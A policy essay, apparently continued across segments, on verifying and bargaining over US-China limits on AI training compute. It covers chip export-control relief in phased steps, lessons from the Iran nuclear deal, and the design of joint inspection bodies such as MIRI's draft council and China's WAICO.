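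A proposal in Congress had been enough to make a foreign chip politically suspect, even though nobody had shown that the chip contained a tracker. A device that openly reported to Americans would presumably face much stronger objections. Beijing may have raised the alarm because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and was bargaining with Washington over trade, which makes the episode an imperfect test. But the suspicion was not absurd, since press reports that August said American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers.

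The supplier is also a technical weakness, because whoever makes a chip could hide something in it. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. They think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, but that separate devices may be the best way to make existing chips verifiable. Experts from both sides would have to vet those devices. Each government could, for example, pick some devices at random from every batch and take them apart before anyone installed the rest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores how to avoid the problem by monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world without a processor that both sides have to trust.

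The device's capabilities may matter even more than who made it. MIRI's draft allows for remote switches, controlled by the Executive Council, that could disable chips if inspectors cannot verify compliance. Baker and colleagues urge caution about tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. A power meter is easy to defend in public, but a switch that lets foreigners help shut down a Chinese data centre would be harder to defend because the regulator accused Nvidia of selling exactly that.

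### Rulings as political cover

Inspectors may also make it easier for a government to defend enforcing the limit. If they report that a site has broken it, the government has to order the operator to stop, and its leader can say he is acting on the inspectors' finding rather than a rival's demand. A favourable report can also help, as when the IAEA's findings triggered sanctions relief for Iran.

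Research on territorial disputes supports the idea. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, argue that leaders who expect trouble at home for making a concession will seek the "political cover" of an international court or arbitrator. They examined nearly 1,500 rounds of talks about disputed territory and found that leaders were more likely to choose a legal ruling when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition and when the public cared a lot about the dispute, which is when a voluntary concession would hurt them most.

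Leaders rarely chose this route, however. According to *Land Feuds and Their Solutions* (2006), an essay on international law, the data cover 1,490 negotiations in 348 disputes between 1919 and 1995, and only 30 negotiations (2%) led to a court or arbitrator. The statistical findings therefore depend on a small number of cases. The data also don't show whether the public forgave leaders for their choices.

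In a survey experiment, 494 Indian respondents read that India had given up two of three disputed islands to China or to Pakistan, and some also read that an international court had ordered it. Mentioning the ruling multiplied the odds of a more approving answer by about 3 when the rival was China and 2.6 when it was Pakistan, but it did not reduce respondents' fear that the rival would make more demands.

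Outside help that isn't binding may give a leader less political cover for making concessions. Quek and Johnston's Chinese respondents approved more of a leader who accepted UN mediation, but a mediator can only suggest a settlement. Beardsley and Lo (2014) argue in *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions* that mediation has substantial limits compared with a legal ruling, especially when each side doubts that the other will keep its word. An inspectorate that could issue binding findings would therefore protect a leader better than one that could only give advice.

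This kind of cover should help Washington more than Beijing. An American president faces an organised opposition and may need votes in the Senate, while Xi does not face competitive elections. Research on World Trade Organization disputes is consistent with this. Rulings that gave the losing government some credit for its policy led to faster compliance when a legislature had to change the law, but had no visible effect when the executive could act alone.

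China's attitude to outside judges depends on the subject. It has changed trade rules after losing cases at the World Trade Organization, but it refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, and declared the tribunal's 2016 ruling null and void. Beijing had negotiated the terms on which it joined the trade body, but insisted that it had never agreed to let a tribunal decide the maritime dispute. It would probably view an AI inspectorate the way it viewed that tribunal unless Chinese officials had helped to write the inspectorate's rules.

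Chinese specialists have at least begun that work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could give the two countries more room to cooperate on AI risks that cross borders.

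## Lifting chip controls in steps

A country can be rewarded when inspectors report that it has kept a limit. For China, the obvious reward is phased relief from American chip export controls, which a Chinese leader could present to his public as Washington backing down.

Beijing could still find the offer demeaning. It considers the controls unjust, so accepting an AI limit to get them lifted might look like giving in to coercion.

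### A schedule with four steps

In the hypothetical schedule below, the limits apply to both countries, but only China receives relief, because only China is under the chip controls. The first step resembles the register of clusters that MIRI's draft requires within 120 days.

| Step | Limit both countries accept | Evidence required | Restriction lifted for China | Snapback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
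| 1 | Each registers every large cluster of AI chips | Inspectors match serial numbers with sales records | Chinese companies may rent more chips in foreign data centres | Operators close the accounts |
| 2 | No training run above 10^26 FLOP | Inspectors count the chips at the largest sites for six months | Licences to buy H200 chips, in quarterly batches | Washington withholds the next batch |
| 3 | No training run above 10^25 FLOP | Inspectors check job logs and the cables between chips | Foreign engineers may service China's advanced chipmaking machines | Engineers and spare parts stop coming |
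| 4 | Short-notice inspections of suspected secret sites | A year without an unresolved finding | Licences to buy newer chips | New licences stop, but China keeps the chips it has |

Suppose China would lose 60 units of value by complying fully and gain 80 from full relief. If it had to comply fully before receiving any relief, and the United States then broke its promise, China would lose all 60 and gain nothing. With four equal steps, China gives up 15, waits for relief worth 20, and continues only if that relief arrives, so it never risks more than 15 on a promise the United States might break.

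Splitting a deal into smaller steps can lead a state to accept terms it would otherwise refuse. Suppose China values full relief from chip controls at 80 and loses 60 by complying fully, and Beijing sees an even chance that Washington will deliver all of the relief or none of it. Complying all at once then has an expected value of 0.5 × (80 − 60) − 0.5 × 60, or −20. If China complies in steps, it would stop after the first disappointment, having lost only 15, so the expected value is 0.5 × (80 − 60) − 0.5 × 15, or 2.5.

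Eight steps would cut the exposure to 7.5 units, but each step needs its own inspection. At six months a step, the process would take four years, and by then better algorithms might have made the original compute thresholds far too lenient.

Negotiators would also struggle to make the steps equal for both sides. Step two would mainly restrict American companies, which train the largest models, while China received H200 chips. The limits would start to burden China at step three. If negotiators left the most demanding limit until the end, China would take its greatest risk when promises are least reliable.

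The last step is the weakest because neither side has any further concessions to wait for. Once China has accepted the final limit, Washington gains nothing more by lifting the last chip controls. If Washington lifts them first, China has all the relief it was promised and can go back to large training runs. Both governments can foresee this. If China expects Washington to cheat at the last step, it has less reason to take the step before it, and the same doubt can undermine each earlier step, back to the first.

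Making the benefits last as long as the limit eases this problem, because then no step is final. Suppose breaking the agreement would gain China 15 units once, and the relief is worth 5 units a year. China would then gain by cheating only if it expected the agreement to end within three years anyway. Yearly chip licences would provide this kind of continuing benefit, unlike a single large delivery.

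However, Washington can later cut off continuing benefits. Moving in steps limits what China loses if relief never arrives, but it protects China much less if Washington withdraws the relief after China has completed all four steps and given up 60 units.

### How easily Washington could take relief back

Some kinds of relief are much easier to reverse than others.

| Form of relief | How quickly Washington could reverse it | What China would keep |
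|---|---|---|
| Cloud access, meaning rented chips in foreign data centres | Within hours, if operators close the accounts | Models it has already trained |
| Licences for future chip sales | Within days | Chips that have already arrived |
| Servicing of chipmaking machines | Over months, as parts wear out | Chips made in the meantime, and what its engineers learned |
| Chips already delivered | Not at all without China's cooperation | Several years of use |

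A government worried about Chinese cheating would start at the top of the table, where relief is easiest to reverse. China would probably rather start at the bottom, because relief that is easier to reverse is worth less to the state receiving it. For example, a company can't plan a large training run around rented chips that it may lose the next day.

Licences are almost as easy to withdraw as cloud access. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls, by sending the company a letter on 9 April 2025. It never issued a formal rule, and by July it had told Nvidia it would grant licences after all.

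Washington would need help from two allies, the Netherlands and Japan, both to grant relief on servicing chipmaking machines and to withdraw it. Rhodium Group names two suppliers, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, that in 2025 could still service machines SMIC relied on to make advanced chips. Well-maintained machines also help China replace American chips, which reduces the value of the other rewards in the table.

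O'Keefe (2024) warned in *Chips for Peace* that a state could leave an agreement and keep the computing power it had received. Washington could reduce this risk for delivered chips by licensing sales only to data centres that inspectors already monitor. If China broke the agreement, it would still have the chips, but the inspectors would know how many there were and where. Remote switches would allow chips to be disabled even after delivery, though Beijing has already reacted badly to the suspicion of one.

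### The Iran nuclear deal

Negotiators with Iran tried both small steps and a very large one. Under an interim agreement that took effect in January 2014, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20%, and the United States and its partners released $4.2 billion of frozen Iranian oil money in eight instalments over six months. Two instalments depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had diluted first half, and then all, of an agreed batch of uranium. No instalment exceeded $550 million, so neither side risked much at a time.

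Iran reached the full agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015. It relied on a single big exchange in which Iran had to act first. Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage, shipped roughly 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016, Implementation Day, and the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions within hours.

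The relief disappointed many Iranians. That April, the governor of Iran's central bank complained that the country had gained "almost nothing". Large European banks stayed away, partly because some American sanctions remained and partly because they feared others would return. The risk of reversal can therefore make relief much less valuable even while it lasts.

The snapback in the Iran nuclear deal was designed so that Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. If any party to the deal told the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

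Iran had no comparable protection. President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's main limits. Iran lost much of its reward for complying when American sanctions returned in two rounds that year. Two weeks after the withdrawal, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve conditions for a new agreement, several of which concerned missiles and Iran's support for armed groups in other countries.

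Iran stayed within the limits for about another year while European governments tried and mostly failed to make up for the lost trade. It began to exceed the limits in mid-2019, and in April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

The snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day process on 28 August, and UN sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. By then Iran's breaches were serious, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. But the timing also reflects the last-step problem, because the Europeans would have lost the snapback if they had waited until it expired. An AI agreement would work better if both sides' enforcement powers lasted as long as the limits.

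China was a party to the Iran deal, so its diplomats saw Washington withdraw firsthand. Washington would have even more freedom to back out of a deal on chip controls, because it can restore them without going to the Security Council. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, can change them in a final rule without prior notice or public comment. It cited that power in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made H200 sales easier.

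But China would have a better remedy than Iran did. Iran took almost two years after first exceeding the limits to enrich uranium to 60%, while a Chinese developer could restart large training runs within days. If the agreement released China from its limits as soon as Washington withdrew earned relief, an American president would have more to lose by leaving. The agreement could also collapse faster, perhaps over a misunderstanding, so it would be sensible to make both sides wait a short time before acting.

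### Why powerful states struggle to reassure

Iran's experience illustrates what the political scientist Reid Pauly calls the "assurance dilemma" in a paper whose abstract appears in Brown University's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). Pauly argues that even severe and believable threats can fail without an assurance that the other state will escape punishment if it complies, because a state that expects punishment either way has no reason to give in. But the actions that make a threat more believable make the assurance less believable. Pauly studies the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme and finds that assurance helped.

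In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a strong state can easily make new demands after the other side has complied. They use this to explain why the United States, despite its enormous military advantage, so often fails to get its way by threats. They suggest that a state can make its assurances more believable by building a reputation for restraint, which requires keeping earlier bargains and not pressing for more.

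They tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the islands it disputes with Japan, and threatened provocations against American forces if Washington refused. The researchers varied which country was militarily stronger in the region. They also varied whether China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam dividing another group of islands, or had pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

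Respondents were more willing to accept China's demand when both the threat and the assurance were credible. Greater Chinese power made the threat more credible but the assurance less so. A single past episode of restraint, towards Vietnam, made the assurance more credible. The respondents were ordinary citizens, but Cebul and colleagues expect officials to think harder about an opponent's next move, which would make assurances matter at least as much to them.

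The experiment put Americans in the position Beijing would be in during an AI negotiation. Washington can offer chip relief only because it and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chips, but that dominance also gives Beijing reason to doubt that the relief will last. Beijing can also consider how Washington has treated others who complied. Cebul and colleagues discuss Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi gave up a fledgling nuclear programme in 2003 after seeking assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011, the United States joined a military campaign against his government.

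Washington could start building a better record by granting a small measure of relief, such as a fixed quota of rented computing, and keeping it in place through a few diplomatic disputes. It could also agree to withdraw relief only after the inspectorate found a breach, or after six months' notice. A determined president could still break these promises, as Trump did with Iran, but would have to do so openly.

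### H20s, H200s and the record since 2025

American policy on chip sales has changed too often to create that kind of reputation. After blocking the H20 in April 2025, the Trump administration added controls on chip design software in May, then withdrew them as part of trade talks. Gordon (2025) reports in *U.S.-China chip war* that in August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China in return for export licences. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that the deal showed American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

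Washington presented the relief in a way that made it harder for any Chinese official to welcome. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", in effect describing the concession as a trap. Press reports in August said that some senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting and that regulators responded by discouraging purchases. Beijing also had other motives, including support for Huawei and the security worries behind its summons of Nvidia.

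On 8 December 2025, Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. The government would collect its share as a tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, passed through the United States. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from a Washington institute that opposed the decision, describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20.

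The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. Officials would now review licence applications case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. The exporter had to certify that American customers would not wait longer for chips, that shipments to China would not exceed half the number sold in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory would test each shipment. The Chinese buyer had to screen its customers and keep unauthorised users off the chips.

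None of these conditions concerned AI safety. Buyers did not have to test their models for dangerous abilities, report training runs or stay below a compute threshold. The relief is therefore little evidence of what China would concede in return for chips. But it shows that a licence can impose obligations on a Chinese data centre, so a future rule could add an AI limit to the existing certificate.

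Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) puts the limit at 75,000 chips per company, which would come to 750,000 in all. Beijing then held up the imports, letting in the first deliveries only in August and case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

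An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100 and more memory. The chips in Hong Kong therefore have roughly two-thirds of the total processing power of the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Beijing was leaving them in storage during a shortage.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of its licensed Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. Kress gave no reason for the halt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A few days later, AsiaOne reported that Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China.

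Meanwhile, Washington was tightening the rules on rented chips. The regulation it filed on 16 November covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H100s. Running at half speed, that many chips would need about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, so rentals below the threshold remain useful for modest training runs but not for frontier ones.

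The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Congress may go further. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Senate bills that would let Congress review licences for advanced chips and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on equipment.

Washington has restricted large chip rentals, the form of relief it could most easily take back. But in doing so it has also created a licensing system through which it could restore access a little at a time.

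### Is relief losing its value to China?

Chip controls were absent from the May 2026 summit in Beijing, partly because China felt less urgency about winning relief from them as it built up its own chip industry, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). The chips stuck in Hong Kong also suggest that relief had become less urgent for China.

Chinese companies seem to disagree with their government. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was selling on the mainland for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. AsiaOne cites a report from July that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but wanted them to run the models on Chinese processors.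 Beijing's import limits help to keep prices high, so they explain part of the increase. But Beijing would not need to make exceptions for training if it had already found a good substitute.

Doubt about whether relief will last may be lowering its value. A company that builds its systems around Nvidia chips could lose its supply if Washington sends another letter restricting sales, and Beijing has good reason to insure against that by supporting Huawei. In 2025, Rhodium Group identified another incentive to invest in Chinese chips. If Washington loosens controls whenever those chips improve, China gets both better domestic products and easier access to foreign ones without having to accept an AI limit.

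H200 licences are therefore probably worth less to Beijing than they were in 2025, and an offer of newer chips would be worth more. Servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China cannot legally buy, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. Access to advanced chipmaking equipment would probably be worth the most in the long run. But Washington would be least willing to offer it, because China could use the equipment to end its dependence on American chips.

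### Whether chips belong in safety talks

Some Americans who want China's cooperation on safety would still refuse to trade chips for it. Sheehan thinks American officials should walk away from the AI dialogue if China wants only a bargain over export controls. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) reject any exchange in which China gets more powerful chips for restricting its open models, which anyone can download. They want specialists to share methods of testing and reducing risks without either side making concessions in return. They add that Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, and that any discussion of export controls should be separate. McGuire, who wants much tighter controls, also favours keeping them out of the talks.

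Keeping safety work separate from chip access makes sense when outsiders cannot easily measure that work. A company that tests its model for bioweapons knowledge only to get chips can run a weak test, and an inspector may not notice. Offering chips in return for precautions could also make Beijing hold back some it would otherwise have taken, to trade them later.

A ceiling on training runs reduces the danger just as much when a government complies grudgingly, provided inspectors can tell whether it complies. Few governments would accept such a ceiling for their own safety alone, so refusing to bargain may mean having no ceiling.

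O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" argues for conditional access. Its name recalls Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered to spread the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and work together to keep dangerous systems away from non-members. The shared benefits would compensate members for regulating, and a state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

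O'Keefe designed the plan around the United States and its democratic allies. Most states willing to follow its rules could join, though O'Keefe left open whether members had to be democracies. The plan would probably work best for countries with no chip industry of their own, because they have no alternative supplier. China is building its own industry, as O'Keefe noted in 2024, and has since turned away hundreds of thousands of chips. Joining a club founded by the United States would also be very difficult for Beijing politically, for the reason Cai Cuihong gave about rules that the United States defines alone.

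The American record also weakens the claim that chips must stay out of bargaining. In July 2025, Lutnick suggested that Washington had allowed exports of the H20 in return for Chinese rare earth magnets, though Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". If Lutnick was right, Beijing has already learned that it can get chips by restricting minerals and then easing the restrictions, a much smaller concession than accepting a ceiling on its AI. The contradiction also shows the risk of announcing an AI limit and chip relief as unrelated decisions, since one official's remark can link them.

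The two governments could keep the technical dialogue free of bargaining, as Sheehan wants, and discuss ceilings and chips in their trade talks. The November rule is an easy place to start. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Washington could offer licences to data centres whose Chinese customers report every training run above 10^25 FLOP to a joint office, and require American companies to report their own runs above that threshold to the same office.

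## Shared roles in running the agreement

A joint office that received reports of training runs from both countries would need rules, a director, a building and a budget. If American officials supplied all of these, China would in effect be reporting to Washington. Beijing could call the same duty a rule it had made if Chinese officials helped write the definitions and one of them ran the office every other year. This would partly address Cai Cuihong's objection to rules that the United States defines alone, and the compute threshold would not have to change.

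| Role | What the rival gains | What it can cost the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | It can strike out wording that its opponents at home would attack | Slower talks, and sometimes a loophole |
| Founding seat on the council | A rank that later members lack | Resentment among those later members |
| Votes | A say in each decision | The proposer can lose votes as well |
| Veto | Nobody can outvote it | A violator can block action against itself |
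| Hosting the secretariat | Prestige and daily contact with the staff | The host controls visas and can put pressure on staff |
| Supplying inspectors | Its own experts help to reach the findings | The two halves of a team may deadlock |
| Public credit | Its leader can claim the idea | Nothing in enforcement, but the proposer has to give up some of the glory |

### Writing the rules and holding office

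China won a useful concession by helping to draft the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. It feared that other countries would use inspections to look around its military sites. American negotiators wanted an inspection to need only a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member executive council, or 26 votes. They settled with China on 30, and China signed in September 1996. Requiring four more votes was a small concession for China's signature, though the treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has used the rule.

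Those negotiations took more than two and a half years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If talks on AI took as long, a developer could train an equally capable model with about a nineteenth of the compute by the time they ended, and a compute threshold chosen at the start would be far too high.

Running a secretariat brings less obvious powers. Fang Liu, a Chinese official, was secretary general of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, from 2015 to 2021. In early 2020 the agency blocked Twitter users who criticised its exclusion of Taiwan, and the US State Department protested. An AI secretariat would almost certainly face the same dispute, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement.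 Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. A Chinese director might block a similar arrangement for AI.

Sharing credit for an agreement requires no enforcement, but leaders are reluctant to do it. When the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962, President Kennedy told his officials not to claim victory. But he also insisted on keeping secret his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, so Nikita Khrushchev could not show the public what he had won. When his colleagues removed him two years later, the humiliation over Cuba was among their complaints. Kennedy's restraint would have helped Khrushchev more if he had been free to announce the American concession.

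### Votes, vetoes and violators

A state that expects to lose votes will want a veto. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activity everywhere. He insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union, which the Americans and their friends could outvote in almost any UN body, refused. It also objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the authority was working.

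A veto can protect a country that breaks the rules. From 2009, a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on how countries were evading sanctions on North Korea. The panel began to look into Russia's arms trade with North Korea, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The panel closed a month later.

MIRI's draft leaves this danger in place. Its two-member Executive Council also appoints the director-general of the technical body and adopts the budget by consensus, and either government can overturn any of the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general may change a compute threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A government that preferred a laxer limit could refuse to agree and let better algorithms weaken the old threshold, although the draft's ban on some AI research would slow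 this.

In the earlier example of a training cap, a veto that cut the political cost from 1.5 to 0.5 would not help the state if it also let the rival block inspections and so lowered the estimated chance of the rival's compliance from 0.9 to 0.7. The loss in security would be as large as the political gain.

In a council of two, taking away the accused party's vote would let the accuser decide alone, so somebody else has to hold the deciding votes. The United States and Iran agreed to such an arrangement in 1981, barely a year after Iranian militants had taken American diplomats hostage. Their claims tribunal in The Hague has nine judges. Each government appoints three, and those six choose three more from other countries. The tribunal has settled nearly 4,000 claims, and it kept going even after two Iranian judges assaulted a Swedish colleague in 1984. Iran had set aside money to pay the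 Americans who won, an advantage that an AI council would lack.

Another solution is to let a majority establish the facts and keep the veto for penalties. The IAEA's board has 35 members, none with a veto. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could have vetoed sanctions. An AI inspectorate built this way could publish a finding against China or the United States over that country's objection. Either country could still veto penalties, so other states could not vote to shut down its data centres.

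### Three possible bodies

| Design | Who decides | How a rival could escape a finding | Main political problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's Executive Council | The United States and China, by consensus | Veto it | Other countries have no vote |
| Trager and colleagues' International AI Organization | An international body certifies each country's regulation | Go without certification and accept the trade losses | The penalty resembles export controls |
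| A UN agency with an elected board | A majority of the board on facts, the Security Council on penalties | Veto the penalty, though not the finding | Washington rejects global governance of AI |

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues set out the second design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). The international organisation they propose would certify countries instead of companies or models. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check that its regulation met an agreed standard. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods had AI anywhere in their supply chain, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

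Beijing might find parts of the plan attractive, since Chinese officials would inspect Chinese data centres and outsiders would mostly judge whether those officials were doing their job. But a country that failed this review could lose access to chips, and China already complains about chip restrictions. The plan also leaves out military AI, so a government could avoid the limits by calling a banned training run military.

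Trager and colleagues take the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, as one of their models. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 without China. China joined in 2007, and a Chinese official, Xiangmin Liu, became its president in 2019. A country that joins late can evidently still lead an organization it didn't help found, at least on a subject where it wants much the same thing as the other members.

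The United Nations has the widest membership but so far the weakest powers over AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states were invited to the dialogue's first session in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, doubts that either initiative can lead to binding rules. Creating a UN agency with inspectors would require a new treaty.

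MIRI's council would be the quickest of the three to set up but would probably cause the most offence. The American and Chinese inspectors could also stop a French university's training run, even though France would have no vote on the rule. If France stayed out, members would deny it advanced chips. Scher and colleagues propose letting the council admit more countries and invite others to its debates. They expect nearly all states to join once the two largest AI powers agree, with sanctions available to press reluctant states.

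UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A council of two countries could avoid much of the resentment from others by making rules only for its own members. Those rules would still cover about four-fifths of the AI compute produced since 2022, on Epoch AI's figures. But Scher and colleagues think the next country would catch up within a couple of years, so the two would eventually have to offer the others more than observer status.

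### The organisation China founded

China has made its own proposals for governing AI instead of waiting to join an organisation led by others. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The 13-point plan favours the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance and calls for testing AI risks, sharing information about threats, and helping developing countries. It is not binding and sets no compute threshold.

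At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia were among those that signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

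*外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a Xinhua report, states that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, so two more were required. The foreign ministry said preparations to get the organisation running were still under way. The United States is not a member.

WAICO in its present form could not police a limit on training runs. According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis, the agreement covers only civilian AI, and WAICO's functions include matching suppliers with customers, training people, coordinating standards and encouraging open-source software. None of these functions involves inspecting data centres.

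WAICO's voting rules are still a clue to what Beijing wants. A council of all members tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, 26 make a quorum, and if all 26 vote, 18 can carry a decision. China has one vote and no veto. In designing the organisation, it took the headquarters, the founding role and the credit, but accepted that other members could outvote it. It accepted little risk by doing so, since WAICO has no power to restrict Chinese companies. Beijing would surely bargain harder over votes in a body with that power.

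Magliveras worries that WAICO could start work with only three members if ratifications come in slowly. He also thinks its founders had Asia and Africa in mind more than the West. That fits Cai's wish to give poorer countries a part in AI governance, but it means WAICO does little to bring the two main rivals together.

Leading Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, partly for that purpose. The association is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network with few staff of its own, and it mainly represents China in international discussions and connects foreign researchers with Chinese ones, whereas the US institute, CAISI, tests models itself.

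The association could supply many of the experts for a joint drafting group, and Beijing could present them as the Chinese half of an equal partnership. But the association is not a regulator and can't order Alibaba to stop a training run. Any promise its experts made would need the backing of a body with legal authority, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which summoned Nvidia over the H20.

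### Washington's answer

The United States had declared its opposition before China proposed WAICO. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, three days before China's plan, directs officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*. He instead offered other countries American technology, which they could build on to chart their "national destiny" (The White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

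The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI models and critical minerals. It began in December 2025 with seven countries and had 25 by August, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. In June, 35 countries also signed a looser American statement on AI. The State Department then drafted a letter to tell those 35 countries that membership "cannot be held alongside" rival initiatives, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The draft did not name China, and the department had not sent it as of mid-August.

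Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both groups, has minerals that the United States wants. Its president praised China's leadership at the WAICO launch. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* describes American signals that Kazakhstan may not be able to stay in both.

If Washington treats even Kazakhstan's membership in WAICO as disloyal, an American president could hardly join. Accepting a limit there would be politically damaging for him, much as accepting one in an American-led body would be for China. A small office belonging to the two governments would be easier to defend, because Kratsios objects to global governance, and the September agreement on a bilateral dialogue shows that the administration will accept at least some joint arrangements.

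### China and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China's history with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks like good evidence that privileged status can win over a hostile state. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it together. Beijing qualified because it had tested its first bomb in October 1964, but it did not yet hold China's seat at the United Nations, and it denounced the treaty as a plot by the two superpowers to keep a nuclear monopoly. It joined in March 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

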